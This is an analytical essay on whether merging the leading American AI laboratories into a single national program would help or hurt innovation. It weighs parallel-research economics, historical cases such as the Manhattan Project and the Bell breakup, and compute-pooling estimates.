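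His 1961 paper on the subject gives an example that the Harvard economist Scherer explains and criticizes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months. When the Air Force builds several prototypes, it finishes a good design if any of them reveals one.

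The first five rows below show Nelson's strategy. The last row shows Scherer's alternative, in which the Air Force builds one prototype at a time and stops when it finds a good design or has built three. The last column adds $1 million for each month until the aircraft is ready.

| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Average cost | Average time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
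| 2 at once | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 at once | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 at once | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 at once | 92% | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |
| Up to 3, one at a time | 78% | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Three are best if each month of delay costs $1 million. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the table's last row, building prototypes one at a time, which is the cheapest choice if the Air Force can wait. The case for parallel work therefore depends on how much saving time is worth.

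The best plan often combines running projects in parallel with running them in sequence. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 5 percent chance of success, and the sponsor wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in later periods, and stops as soon as one succeeds.

AI research partly fits Nelson's conditions. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more computation than GPT-2 did, so early tests of a new method can need little computation compared with training a frontier model. But in Nelson's example, a single customer pays for every prototype, so the example supports trying several approaches, not necessarily having several organizations. Nelson went further and warned against "damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

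### When several attempts share the same error

Parallel attempts help only if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose five teams each have a 20 percent chance of solving a problem. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67, or 67 percent.

Now suppose all five teams rely on the same assumption, which has a 20 percent chance of being right and determines whether they succeed. The probability of a solution is then only 20 percent. If the five teams belong to two laboratories, each with its own assumption, the probability is 36 percent. The number of teams and the average number of successes are the same in all three cases.

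Research at separate organizations is not necessarily independent. Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *The simple economics of research portfolios* that researchers often know about the same problems and many of the same ways to approach them. For example, several companies followed OpenAI's mistaken scaling rule, so having more companies did not initially produce more variety.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) use a longer example of a shared error, from medicine, to argue for diverse teams of AI agents. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on that explanation nearly disappeared. A few dissenters kept working on it, and evidence published in 1984 showed that bacteria were responsible. Singer and Garzino Demo also cite studies of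 research communities in which closely connected groups with similar methods settled on an answer too early, while partly separate groups kept considering alternatives for longer.

A merger could make research teams less independent even if it kept every team. Teams that share managers, software and data are more likely to make the same mistakes, as when OpenAI's second study of scaling repeated faults from its first.

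### One veto or several chances

Someone also has to decide which ideas to fund. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at each level, with polyarchies, where any of several decision-makers can approve it. One person can veto a project in a hierarchy, while someone in a polyarchy who fails to persuade one funder can try another.

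Suppose 10 out of 100 ideas are good and 90 are bad. A reviewer approves 60 percent of the good ideas and 20 percent of the bad ones. Two such reviewers make mistakes independently. Each good idea that goes ahead gains $10 million, and each bad one loses either $1 million or $5 million.

| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Net gain if a bad project loses $1 million | Net gain if a bad project loses $5 million |
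|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers must approve | 3.6 | 3.6 | $32.4 million | $18.0 million |
| Only one reviewer decides | 6.0 | 18.0 | $42.0 million | −$30.0 million |
| Either reviewer can approve | 8.4 | 32.4 | $51.6 million | −$78.0 million |

Letting either of two reviewers approve a project works best when failures are cheap, while requiring both to agree is better when failures are expensive. A small experiment with a new kind of attention therefore needs less scrutiny than a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

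Sah and Stiglitz concluded that the conditions favouring polyarchies "appear to be more plausible". In a later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), they added committees to the comparison and weighed the benefits of more thorough review against its cost.

The two forms correspond only loosely to the distinction between one organization and many. Google behaved like a polyarchy when Jakob Uszkoreit found another team for the idea that became the transformer. A single program could preserve the freedom to take an idea elsewhere by giving several research directors their own budgets, as long as nobody above them could easily take those budgets away.

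### The case for merging

Competitors waste some of their work. In the example with five independent teams, the average number of successes is one, but the chance of at least one success is only 67 percent. About a third of the successes therefore duplicate another team's. Rivals may also build similar software, collect similar data and repeat experiments that have already failed elsewhere, because companies rarely publish their failures.

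Merged teams can also learn from one another sooner. Scherer found that running projects one after another becomes more attractive when each project's results improve the next one's chances. Running them in parallel becomes more attractive when teams can learn from each other as they work. Both benefits depend on teams sharing their findings, which secretive rivals have reason to avoid.

Economies of scale may matter even more in AI. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Five laboratories that could each afford a model of only 20 billion parameters would have missed the benefit, but one laboratory with their combined budget might have seen it.

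Pooling resources has to improve a project's chances a great deal to make up for the lost independence. If five independent teams each had a 20 percent chance of success, a merged team would need a 67 percent chance to match them, more than three times what each had before. That might be realistic for an experiment that needs an enormous computer, but it is much less likely for a problem that mainly needs a new idea.

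Coordinating parallel projects is also difficult. RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* says parallel development is not always appropriate and advises planners to assess technical risks and carefully manage how the parts fit together.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, often the model for recent proposals for a national AI program, was a single organization that ran competing approaches. Its scientists understood the basic physics of a nuclear chain reaction but not how to produce enough material or build a working weapon. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes a meeting in October 1942 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, asked how much material a bomb would need. The scientists said their estimate was accurate to within a factor of ten. Groves compared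 himself to a caterer who had to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

A bomb could use either uranium-235, which is hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which is made in a nuclear reactor. In May 1942, officials were considering five production methods that they expected to cost about $100 million each. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned that if they dropped any too early they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The project later built full-scale plants for both materials. It also pursued two bomb designs, a gun that fired one piece of material into another and an implosion device that used explosives to compress a plutonium core.

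By mid-1944 the Manhattan Project had a workable design for a uranium bomb but not enough uranium, because its two separation methods were not enriching it enough. The project was also going to have plutonium, but the plutonium from its reactor underwent spontaneous fission, splitting without an outside trigger, five times as often as earlier samples. A gun-type plutonium bomb would therefore start its chain reaction too soon and fizzle, and the project had no other workable design for plutonium.

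Central control helped the project recover. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, reorganized it within two weeks to concentrate on implosion, which until then had been a backup. He also suggested that thermal diffusion, a separation method the project had rejected, could enrich uranium slightly before another plant took over. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental plant. By April 1945 the project had found that the best sequence was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. Rival companies would have found it much harder to combine their plants this way. Lenfle argues that parallel projects need powerful managers who can see all of them and move people and money between them.

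But thermal diffusion survived because Philip Abelson had developed it outside the project, working independently for the US Navy. Centralized selection also missed a good long-term option when the project cancelled its plans for a centrifuge plant in November 1942. Scherer notes that centrifuges later became the preferred method of low-income countries.

The Manhattan Project shows that a single program can keep competing approaches alive when its leaders are willing to fund them. It offers less evidence about whether such a program can find goals that nobody has set. The project's leaders knew they wanted a bomb, while the transformer team wanted better translation and did not set out to build a general assistant. Groves also had nearly unlimited resources and feared that Germany would finish first. The United States did not have several independent bomb programs to compare with his, so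 nobody can say whether that approach would have been slower.

### The breakup of the Bell System

The Bell System provides better numerical evidence because researchers can compare innovation before and after its breakup. Until 1984 it controlled more than 85 percent of local telephone service in the United States and made most of the country's telephone equipment. It also owned Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. Work there has won nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). This is some of the strongest historical evidence that a monopoly can support excellent research.

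The US government sued Bell in 1974, accusing it of using its local networks to shut out competing equipment makers and long-distance companies. Bell's parent company, AT&T, agreed in January 1982 to give up the local telephone companies, and the separation took effect two years later. The independent local companies could then buy equipment from anyone.

Watzinger and Schnitzer counted patents by American inventors in 232 groups of technologies where Bell had been active before the lawsuit. They compared these with patents in 6,144 related groups where Bell had been largely or entirely inactive. Patenting in the two sets followed similar trends until 1982, which makes it more likely that the breakup caused the later difference.

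| Measure | Change after the breakup | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All patents in Bell's fields | +19.0% | 7.0% to 31.1% |
| Patents by other companies | +20.8% | 7.7% to 34.0% |
| Variety of technologies with new patents | +7.0% | 1.2% to 12.8% |
| The same, without Bell's patents | +8.9% | 3.9% to 14.9% |

The overall increase was about 1,065 patents a year. About 63 percent of it came from inventors or companies that already had patents, so many capable rivals existed before the breakup. Bell's own patents fell by 24 percent compared with an estimate based on IBM, Kodak and General Electric. Yet Bell's successors produced about 16 additional highly cited patents a year, so its best research did not obviously suffer.

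An earlier episode shows how a veto can hold back an invention. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Laboratories in 1934. AT&T's management kept it secret because it feared that people would use the telephone less if someone might record them. Hickman had no other American telephone network of similar size to offer it to.

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and the United States created a new patent court in 1982 that may have encouraged companies to file more. But research spending at other telecommunications companies also rose, from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that patents in oil-related fields rose by 14.9 percent after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911.

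Most of the breakup's effect came from giving other companies access to customers; it did not divide Bell Laboratories into many competing research groups. The result therefore applies best to an AI program that would keep outsiders from getting chips, customers or permission to train large models, and less well to a merger that left outsiders free to compete. Some of the benefits also went to foreign manufacturers, which entered the American market. In 1978 the United States exported $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment than it imported, but by 1988 it imported $2.6 billion more than it exported. A government that wanted a national lead might count this against competition.

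### Pharmaceutical mergers

Drug company mergers are a more direct test because they combine research departments. Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019), in *How mergers affect innovation*, studied mergers between competing drug companies in Europe, using propensity score matching to compare companies affected by a merger with similar ones that were not. Patents and research spending fell substantially at the merged companies.

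Some of this decline could be efficient. If two companies are developing nearly the same drug, the merged company may sensibly drop one of the projects. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Is industry consolidation stifling pharma innovation?* (2016) quotes the researchers acknowledging this. But according to Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*, patents and research spending also fell by more than 20 percent within four years at competitors that had not merged. Those companies had no newly acquired projects to drop, so a more likely explanation is that they faced less pressure to innovate.

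Companies may merge because they expect their research to do badly, and matching them with other companies by size or past patents may not account for that. Cattivelli, Cojoc and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the research for the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, describe the effect of mergers on drug innovation as unclear.

The goals of drug research are often better defined than those of AI research, since companies can see which diseases lack good treatments. Research declined after these mergers even though rivals remained, whereas a single AI program would have no domestic rivals. But a government could order the program to keep spending, so a merged company's financial reasons for cutting research might not apply.

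### Soviet computers

Soviet institutes and factories had developed several families of computers, many of which could not run each other's programs. In the late 1960s the government decided to consolidate around a new Unified System based on the System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. Engineers who had worked on Soviet designs moved to the new program, and lines such as the Ural and the Minsk ended.

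There were good reasons for the decision. A common design let different machines share software, and a proven foreign model reduced the risk of choosing badly. But following an existing model meant a built-in delay. The first Unified System machines appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the next generation, System/370.

Some domestic design continued after the decision. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow had created the BESM-6, which stayed in production for years, and the institute later developed the Elbrus computers. It is hard to know how well the abandoned designs would have done, because Soviet factories had trouble making reliable chips and disk drives for any computer.

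This case is a warning about choosing one approach more than about merging laboratories. Those running the Soviet program knew exactly what to build because an outside rival had already built it. A country behind in AI might reasonably accept the risk of committing to one approach for the same reason, but a country already ahead would have nobody to copy.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023 Alphabet merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said combining their talent and computing resources would speed up progress. The merger is the most relevant case, but there is less evidence about its effects than for any of the others.

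The two laboratories' earlier work shows why Alphabet might have wanted to merge them. DeepMind published its Chinchilla rule at the end of March 2022. Days later, Google published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per parameter. Under DeepMind's rule, the best use of the same computation would have been to train a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. It is not publicly known when Google's team learned of DeepMind's results, but a joint program could have tested the rule before committing to PaLM.

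Being separate may also have helped DeepMind find the rule, because its researchers had their own models and training methods and were free to question the approach that OpenAI and Google were following. A merger would have made the correction easier to share, but not necessarily easier to discover.

The combined laboratory developed Gemini and released the first version in December 2023, eight months after the merger, so the merger did not prevent Google from producing a competitive model quickly. But it may not have made Google faster, because work on large models was already under way and ChatGPT had given the company an urgent reason to speed up. The complaints about bureaucracy and the stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind are also hard to attribute to the merger, since other companies became more secretive too.

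No published study compares Google DeepMind's discoveries with what Google Brain and DeepMind would probably have achieved separately. Such a study would be difficult because Google DeepMind now publishes less about its most important work. Its main rivals also stayed outside the merger, so Google could still hire their researchers, read what they published and compare its models with theirs.

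## What would a single AI program lose, and what would it gain?

Merging the leading American laboratories would give one organization more than three times the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which would allow larger training runs about a year sooner. It would also leave researchers with fewer places to take a rejected idea. Nobody has measured how much that would slow the discovery of new methods, but a large enough slowdown would cancel the gain within a few years.

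### Who has proposed it

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Three months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026). In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy.

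Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, although he did not think this very likely. Around that time, he was renegotiating OpenAI's contract terms with the Pentagon, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that he later told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts" everyone else's graphics chips.

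Other proposals concern ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to give the government half the stock of each leading AI company and equal representation on its board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. President Trump was also interested in public stakes (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). In an interview published on 1 October 2026, he ruled out nationalizing the frontier laboratories but said he "might" take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In late November he said the same about Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

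Ackerman (2026) went further at the end of October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich men should not control. After many readers took his column for a bailout plan, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry.

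In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for political control like those now made about AI. The Hindustan Times editorial *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* warns that even a small public stake invites political interference, citing the French government's use of its Renault shares to prevent factory closures. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize their AI companies, but argues that nationalization usually begins with stakes, government contracts and control over computing power, and that in this sense it has already started.

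AI companies could still compete under public ownership. A government could own half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic without merging them, although directors who sat on both boards might discourage the companies from duplicating each other's work. Ackerman's argument is about who controls AI, and he could get what he wants with one public laboratory or several.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what they will do about AI.

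### What pooling the computers would gain

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, July 2025) considers a national program that takes over private companies' AI chips and spends the same share of American GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak, 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion a year today. It estimates that the program could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and two years ahead of the trend. Merging the existing computers without the extra spending would bring scaling forward by about one year.

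The one-year figure comes from a simple comparison. Berg and Ho estimated that a merged program would have four to five times as much computing power as the largest existing project. If the largest project normally grows g-fold each year and a merger makes it M times larger at once, then

years gained = log M / log g

With M at 4.5 and g at 4, the result is 1.1 years. This assumes the program would use the same share of its computers for its largest training run as a company does now.

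Newer figures give a slightly smaller gain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic at least 1 million, and Elon Musk's company xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together had roughly 15 percent of the world's 16 million in operation, or 2.4 million. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, but they are enough to repeat the calculation:

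| What the program pools | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Multiple of OpenAI's | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.7 million | 1.6 | 4 months |
| All five frontier laboratories | 5.8 million | 3.4 | 11 months |
| Every AI chip operating in the world | 16 million | 9.4 | 19 months |

The last row is an upper limit that no American program could reach. Most of the world's AI chips are used for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see or serving cloud customers. So a program that took more than the frontier laboratories' share would have to shut down some of those services.

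Even the 11-month estimate may be too high. The laboratories' chips are in different places and come from different designers. xAI's are mostly in Memphis, while Anthropic's include Amazon chips in Indiana equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. Using all of the laboratories' chips for one training run would require new software and very fast connections, or years of waiting for replacements. Berg and Ho also point out that developers need smaller trial runs before a very large one, and extra chips don't help much when each trial depends on the results of the last.

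Extra government money would also matter less now. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about four times the Apollo-sized budget that Berg and Ho imagined.

The gain from merging could shrink further as the market becomes more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the world, and Epoch AI calculates that at recent rates their combined share could rise from 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years. If each ended up with half of all frontier computing power, merging them would only double the size of the largest project. With fourfold annual growth, that would equal six months of growth.

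### What might be lost

The most detailed analysis of the other side is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), in which Hadshar and Davidson weigh the effects of merging all Western AGI projects. They list several reasons pooled computing power might not put the United States further ahead. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean less innovation. China might respond by merging its own laboratories or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Hadshar and Davidson do not estimate the size of these effects. They conclude that centralization is probably harmful overall, but mainly because it would concentrate power, and they stress their uncertainty.

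One online commenter on the analysis expected a merger to slow progress. He argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, software and which research to pursue, so a badly run organization with ten times the budget could still achieve less than a well-run one. A single program would probably also be managed less well than the best of several competitors. If management quality were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, one organization would score 50 on average, while the best of five would average 83. The government could avoid some of this loss if it could identify the best-run laboratory and put it in charge.

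One of the analysts tentatively agreed with the commenter, but could imagine changing their mind if a merger provided much more computing power. Berg and Ho were more optimistic and thought it "pretty clear" that a unified project could speed up AI progress very substantially. But they mainly estimated the growth of computing power and did not try to measure how a merger would affect the discovery of methods.

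The government's recent record somewhat supports the pessimists. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the federal center that tests AI systems has a budget of only $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. This is weak evidence about a national program, which would have a far larger budget and the president's attention, and so might attract better managers.

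A rough calculation shows how large the loss would have to be to matter. Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance every eight months is equivalent to multiplying everyone's computing power by 2.8 each year. A merger of the five laboratories multiplies computing power by 3.4, but only once, while slower progress on methods costs more every year:

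| Slowdown in progress on methods | Time until the loss cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 years |
| 50% | 2.3 years |
| 100% | 1.2 years |

If the slowdown were 50 percent, for example, better methods would multiply computing power by 1.7 a year instead of 2.8. The program would fall behind by a factor of 1.7 each year and lose its 3.4-fold advantage after 2.3 years. The calculation favors competition in one respect, because it leaves out the possibility that researchers with more computing power would find better methods faster. It also leaves out the work that rivals duplicate.

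Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the decisive stage of AI development will last. Someone who thinks it will be over within two years has good reason to want the extra computing power now, even if it means a large slowdown later. Someone who expects important discoveries to continue for a decade should worry more about where those discoveries will come from.

### A thought experiment

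Suppose the United States had merged its leading AI laboratories at the start of 2016, 2019 or 2022. The program would have included Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Anthropic by 2022. DeepMind would have stayed outside because it was in London, even though an American company owned it. Universities could still have done their own research. The table shows who originated each innovation, with shared credit split equally, and a guess about whether the program's leaders would have supported it.

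| Innovation | Credit to likely members | Credit to others | Would leaders have funded it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts, 2017 | Half | Half: Jagiellonian University, Poland | Uncertain, since earlier attempts had shown little benefit |
| Transformer, 2017 | All | None | Doubtful, since colleagues had turned the idea down |
| RLHF, 2017 | Half | Half: DeepMind | Probably, since it was cheap, though its uses looked remote |
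| Scaling laws, 2020 | Half | Half: Johns Hopkins | Probably, since they help to plan spending |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | All | None | It hardly needed funding |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2025 | None | All: DeepSeek and Moonshot | Probably, but perhaps in a different form |

Likely members account for 3.5 of the six innovations. A program founded in 2016 could have affected all six. One founded in 2019 could have affected only the last three, of which likely members account for 1.5. One founded at the start of 2022 could have affected only reinforcement learning for reasoning, because Google had almost finished its chain-of-thought paper by then. If the program had belonged to an alliance that included Britain, DeepMind's share of RLHF would raise the members' total to four of six.

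The 2016 program would have put the transformer at the greatest risk. Early in 2017 the transformer was only about as good as the alternatives, so a director trying to avoid duplication might have told everyone to work on Facebook's convolutional design. But the first transformers needed only eight chips, so a small team with a sympathetic manager might have finished the project anyway.

In 2019, a single program could easily have backed the wrong kind of language model. BERT was ahead of GPT-1 on standard tests, so the program's leaders might have chosen BERT and refused to pay for GPT-3. Researchers would then have had no model large enough for chain-of-thought prompting to work, and hobbyists would have had nothing to experiment with. But a program with a national budget might instead have accepted Noam Shazeer's proposal for a huge transformer and built something like GPT-3 sooner than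 OpenAI did.

The 2022 program would have included OpenAI's researchers, so it might have developed a model like o1 itself. Its leaders might have preferred reward models that check each step, because OpenAI was investing in them and they seemed a natural way to teach reasoning. DeepSeek and Moonshot could still have tried the simpler approach, but they might have taken longer if the program had kept secret how much reinforcement learning could improve reasoning.

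The thought experiment cannot prove that a single program would have lost any of these ideas. The last column depends on guesses about people who never held these jobs, and hindsight makes rejected ideas look better than they did at the time. The thought experiment also covers only six ideas that succeeded, so it leaves out the bad projects that a careful director would have stopped and the discoveries that a larger program might have made but separate companies missed.

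### Three ways to organize a program

A program with one team could put nearly all its computing power into a single model. Everyone would share the same software and results, so nobody would unknowingly repeat a colleague's failed experiment. But one manager's veto would do the most damage under this design. A mistake such as OpenAI's faulty scaling rule would also be harder to notice, because nobody would be training models with different methods.

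Competing teams inside one program would reduce that danger. General Groves used them to keep several routes to the atomic bomb open, and Hadshar and Davidson expect that teams within a single AI project might still race one another. But the competition would last only as long as the program's leaders wanted. A team that lost their support could not look for another investor, and its members could not join a domestic rival. Giving teams budgets and computers that the leaders could not easily take back would help the competition last.

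A third possibility is to pool the computers but keep the laboratories separate. Sharing a larger computer does not by itself allow larger training runs. If five laboratories take 20-day turns using all the chips, each can do only as much computation as it could with a fifth of the chips for 100 days. For one laboratory to train a larger model, others have to give up part of their share, and someone has to decide which ones.

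A compromise could keep a large amount of independent research going and might shorten the program's head start by only three or four months. If the program reserved 30 percent of its 5.8 million H100-equivalents for independent laboratories and universities, they would have 1.7 million, as much as OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2025. The shared project would have 4 million, 2.4 times as much as OpenAI had, and would gain about seven months instead of 11.

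Hadshar and Davidson also suggest preserving competition by letting many companies adapt the program's models and sell access to them. This would keep much of the variety in post-training, where small groups have often improved on the work of large companies. It would do less for pre-training and network design, because outsiders would receive a finished model. Independent companies have to compete to survive, but Hadshar and Davidson warn that these arrangements would be a matter of policy, which a government could reverse.

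Parts of the pooled design already exist. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, brings together the Energy Department's laboratories, companies and universities to use AI in scientific research. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). A related platform, National Compute, combines capacity from laboratories and cloud providers and offers researchers $100 million in computing credits. National Compute's target is 2 gigawatts by 2030, about what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025, according to the Russian trade report *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). Neither effort merges the companies' own research on frontier models.

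Shared computers cannot make up for a lack of researchers to use them. Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) reports that companies had committed more than $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission by October, while the administration continued to cut federal funding for other research. An AI program that depended on universities for new ideas would need to fund salaries and students as well as chips.

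New companies also add variety, which a single program could protect or destroy depending on its design. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that *The Economist* counted 29 research laboratories founded over two years, many by researchers who had left large companies. Together they raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product, so investors were willing to pay for research that might take years to produce anything useful. These laboratories could continue alongside a national program if they could still buy chips, but many would probably close or join the program if it had first claim on every new chip.

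### Ideas from China

Merging the American laboratories into one program would not end all competition, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would remain outside it. The program's researchers could continue to read Chinese papers and download Chinese models while keeping their own discoveries secret. For a while, the United States might gain more ideas than it gave away.

Chinese developers would lose more at first, since they have built on American work from the transformer to Nvidia's LatentMoE. But American companies can also use the papers and models that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish. If China responded to an American program by merging its own laboratories, as Hadshar and Davidson think it might, those papers and models could stop appearing, and each country would have to rediscover what the other already knew.

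Researchers in a secret American program could still read papers like the one from Montreal that introduced attention, but researchers in Montreal or Edinburgh could no longer examine the program's methods and find mistakes or improvements.

The program could limit the damage by keeping a model's parameters secret while still publishing findings about learning rates or network design after a delay. But the most useful findings are also the ones a government would most want to keep from a rival.

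### Could AI systems replace the lost variety?

AI systems do a growing share of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that by November, a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's work had raised fears that systems would soon be able to train more powerful successors by themselves.

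If AI systems can do research, a single program could run thousands of them and try far more ideas than its human staff have time for. An engineer whose manager rejected a proposal could ask a few AI agents to test it overnight. Many new methods take little computation to test, so a program could run very many of these experiments. Agents could also revisit ideas that people had abandoned for poor reasons.

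However, more attempts do not necessarily bring more variety. Copies of one model have the same training, so if a blind spot prevents the model from proposing a certain idea, a thousand copies won't propose it either. Separately trained models are not fully independent, because they learn from similar text, but they are more likely to have different blind spots. A merger would reduce these differences if everyone used the program's best model.

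Singer and Garzino Demo's case for diverse teams of AI agents applies to a single AI program. Identical agents could agree on a wrong answer and stop looking, as researchers did when they settled too early on stomach acid as the cause of ulcers. Telling the agents to disagree or giving them different information might help, but nobody knows how well this would replace the differences between separately trained models.

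Automation would also increase both the loss and the gain from merging. If AI systems doubled the normal pace of progress on methods, a merger that halved that pace would use up its computing advantage in 1.2 years, instead of the 2.3 calculated earlier. But AI agents need computing power, so pooling the chips would let a program run more of them. The program could try to keep its variety by training several research models with different data and methods, but each would then get a smaller share of the computing power that was the main reason for merging.
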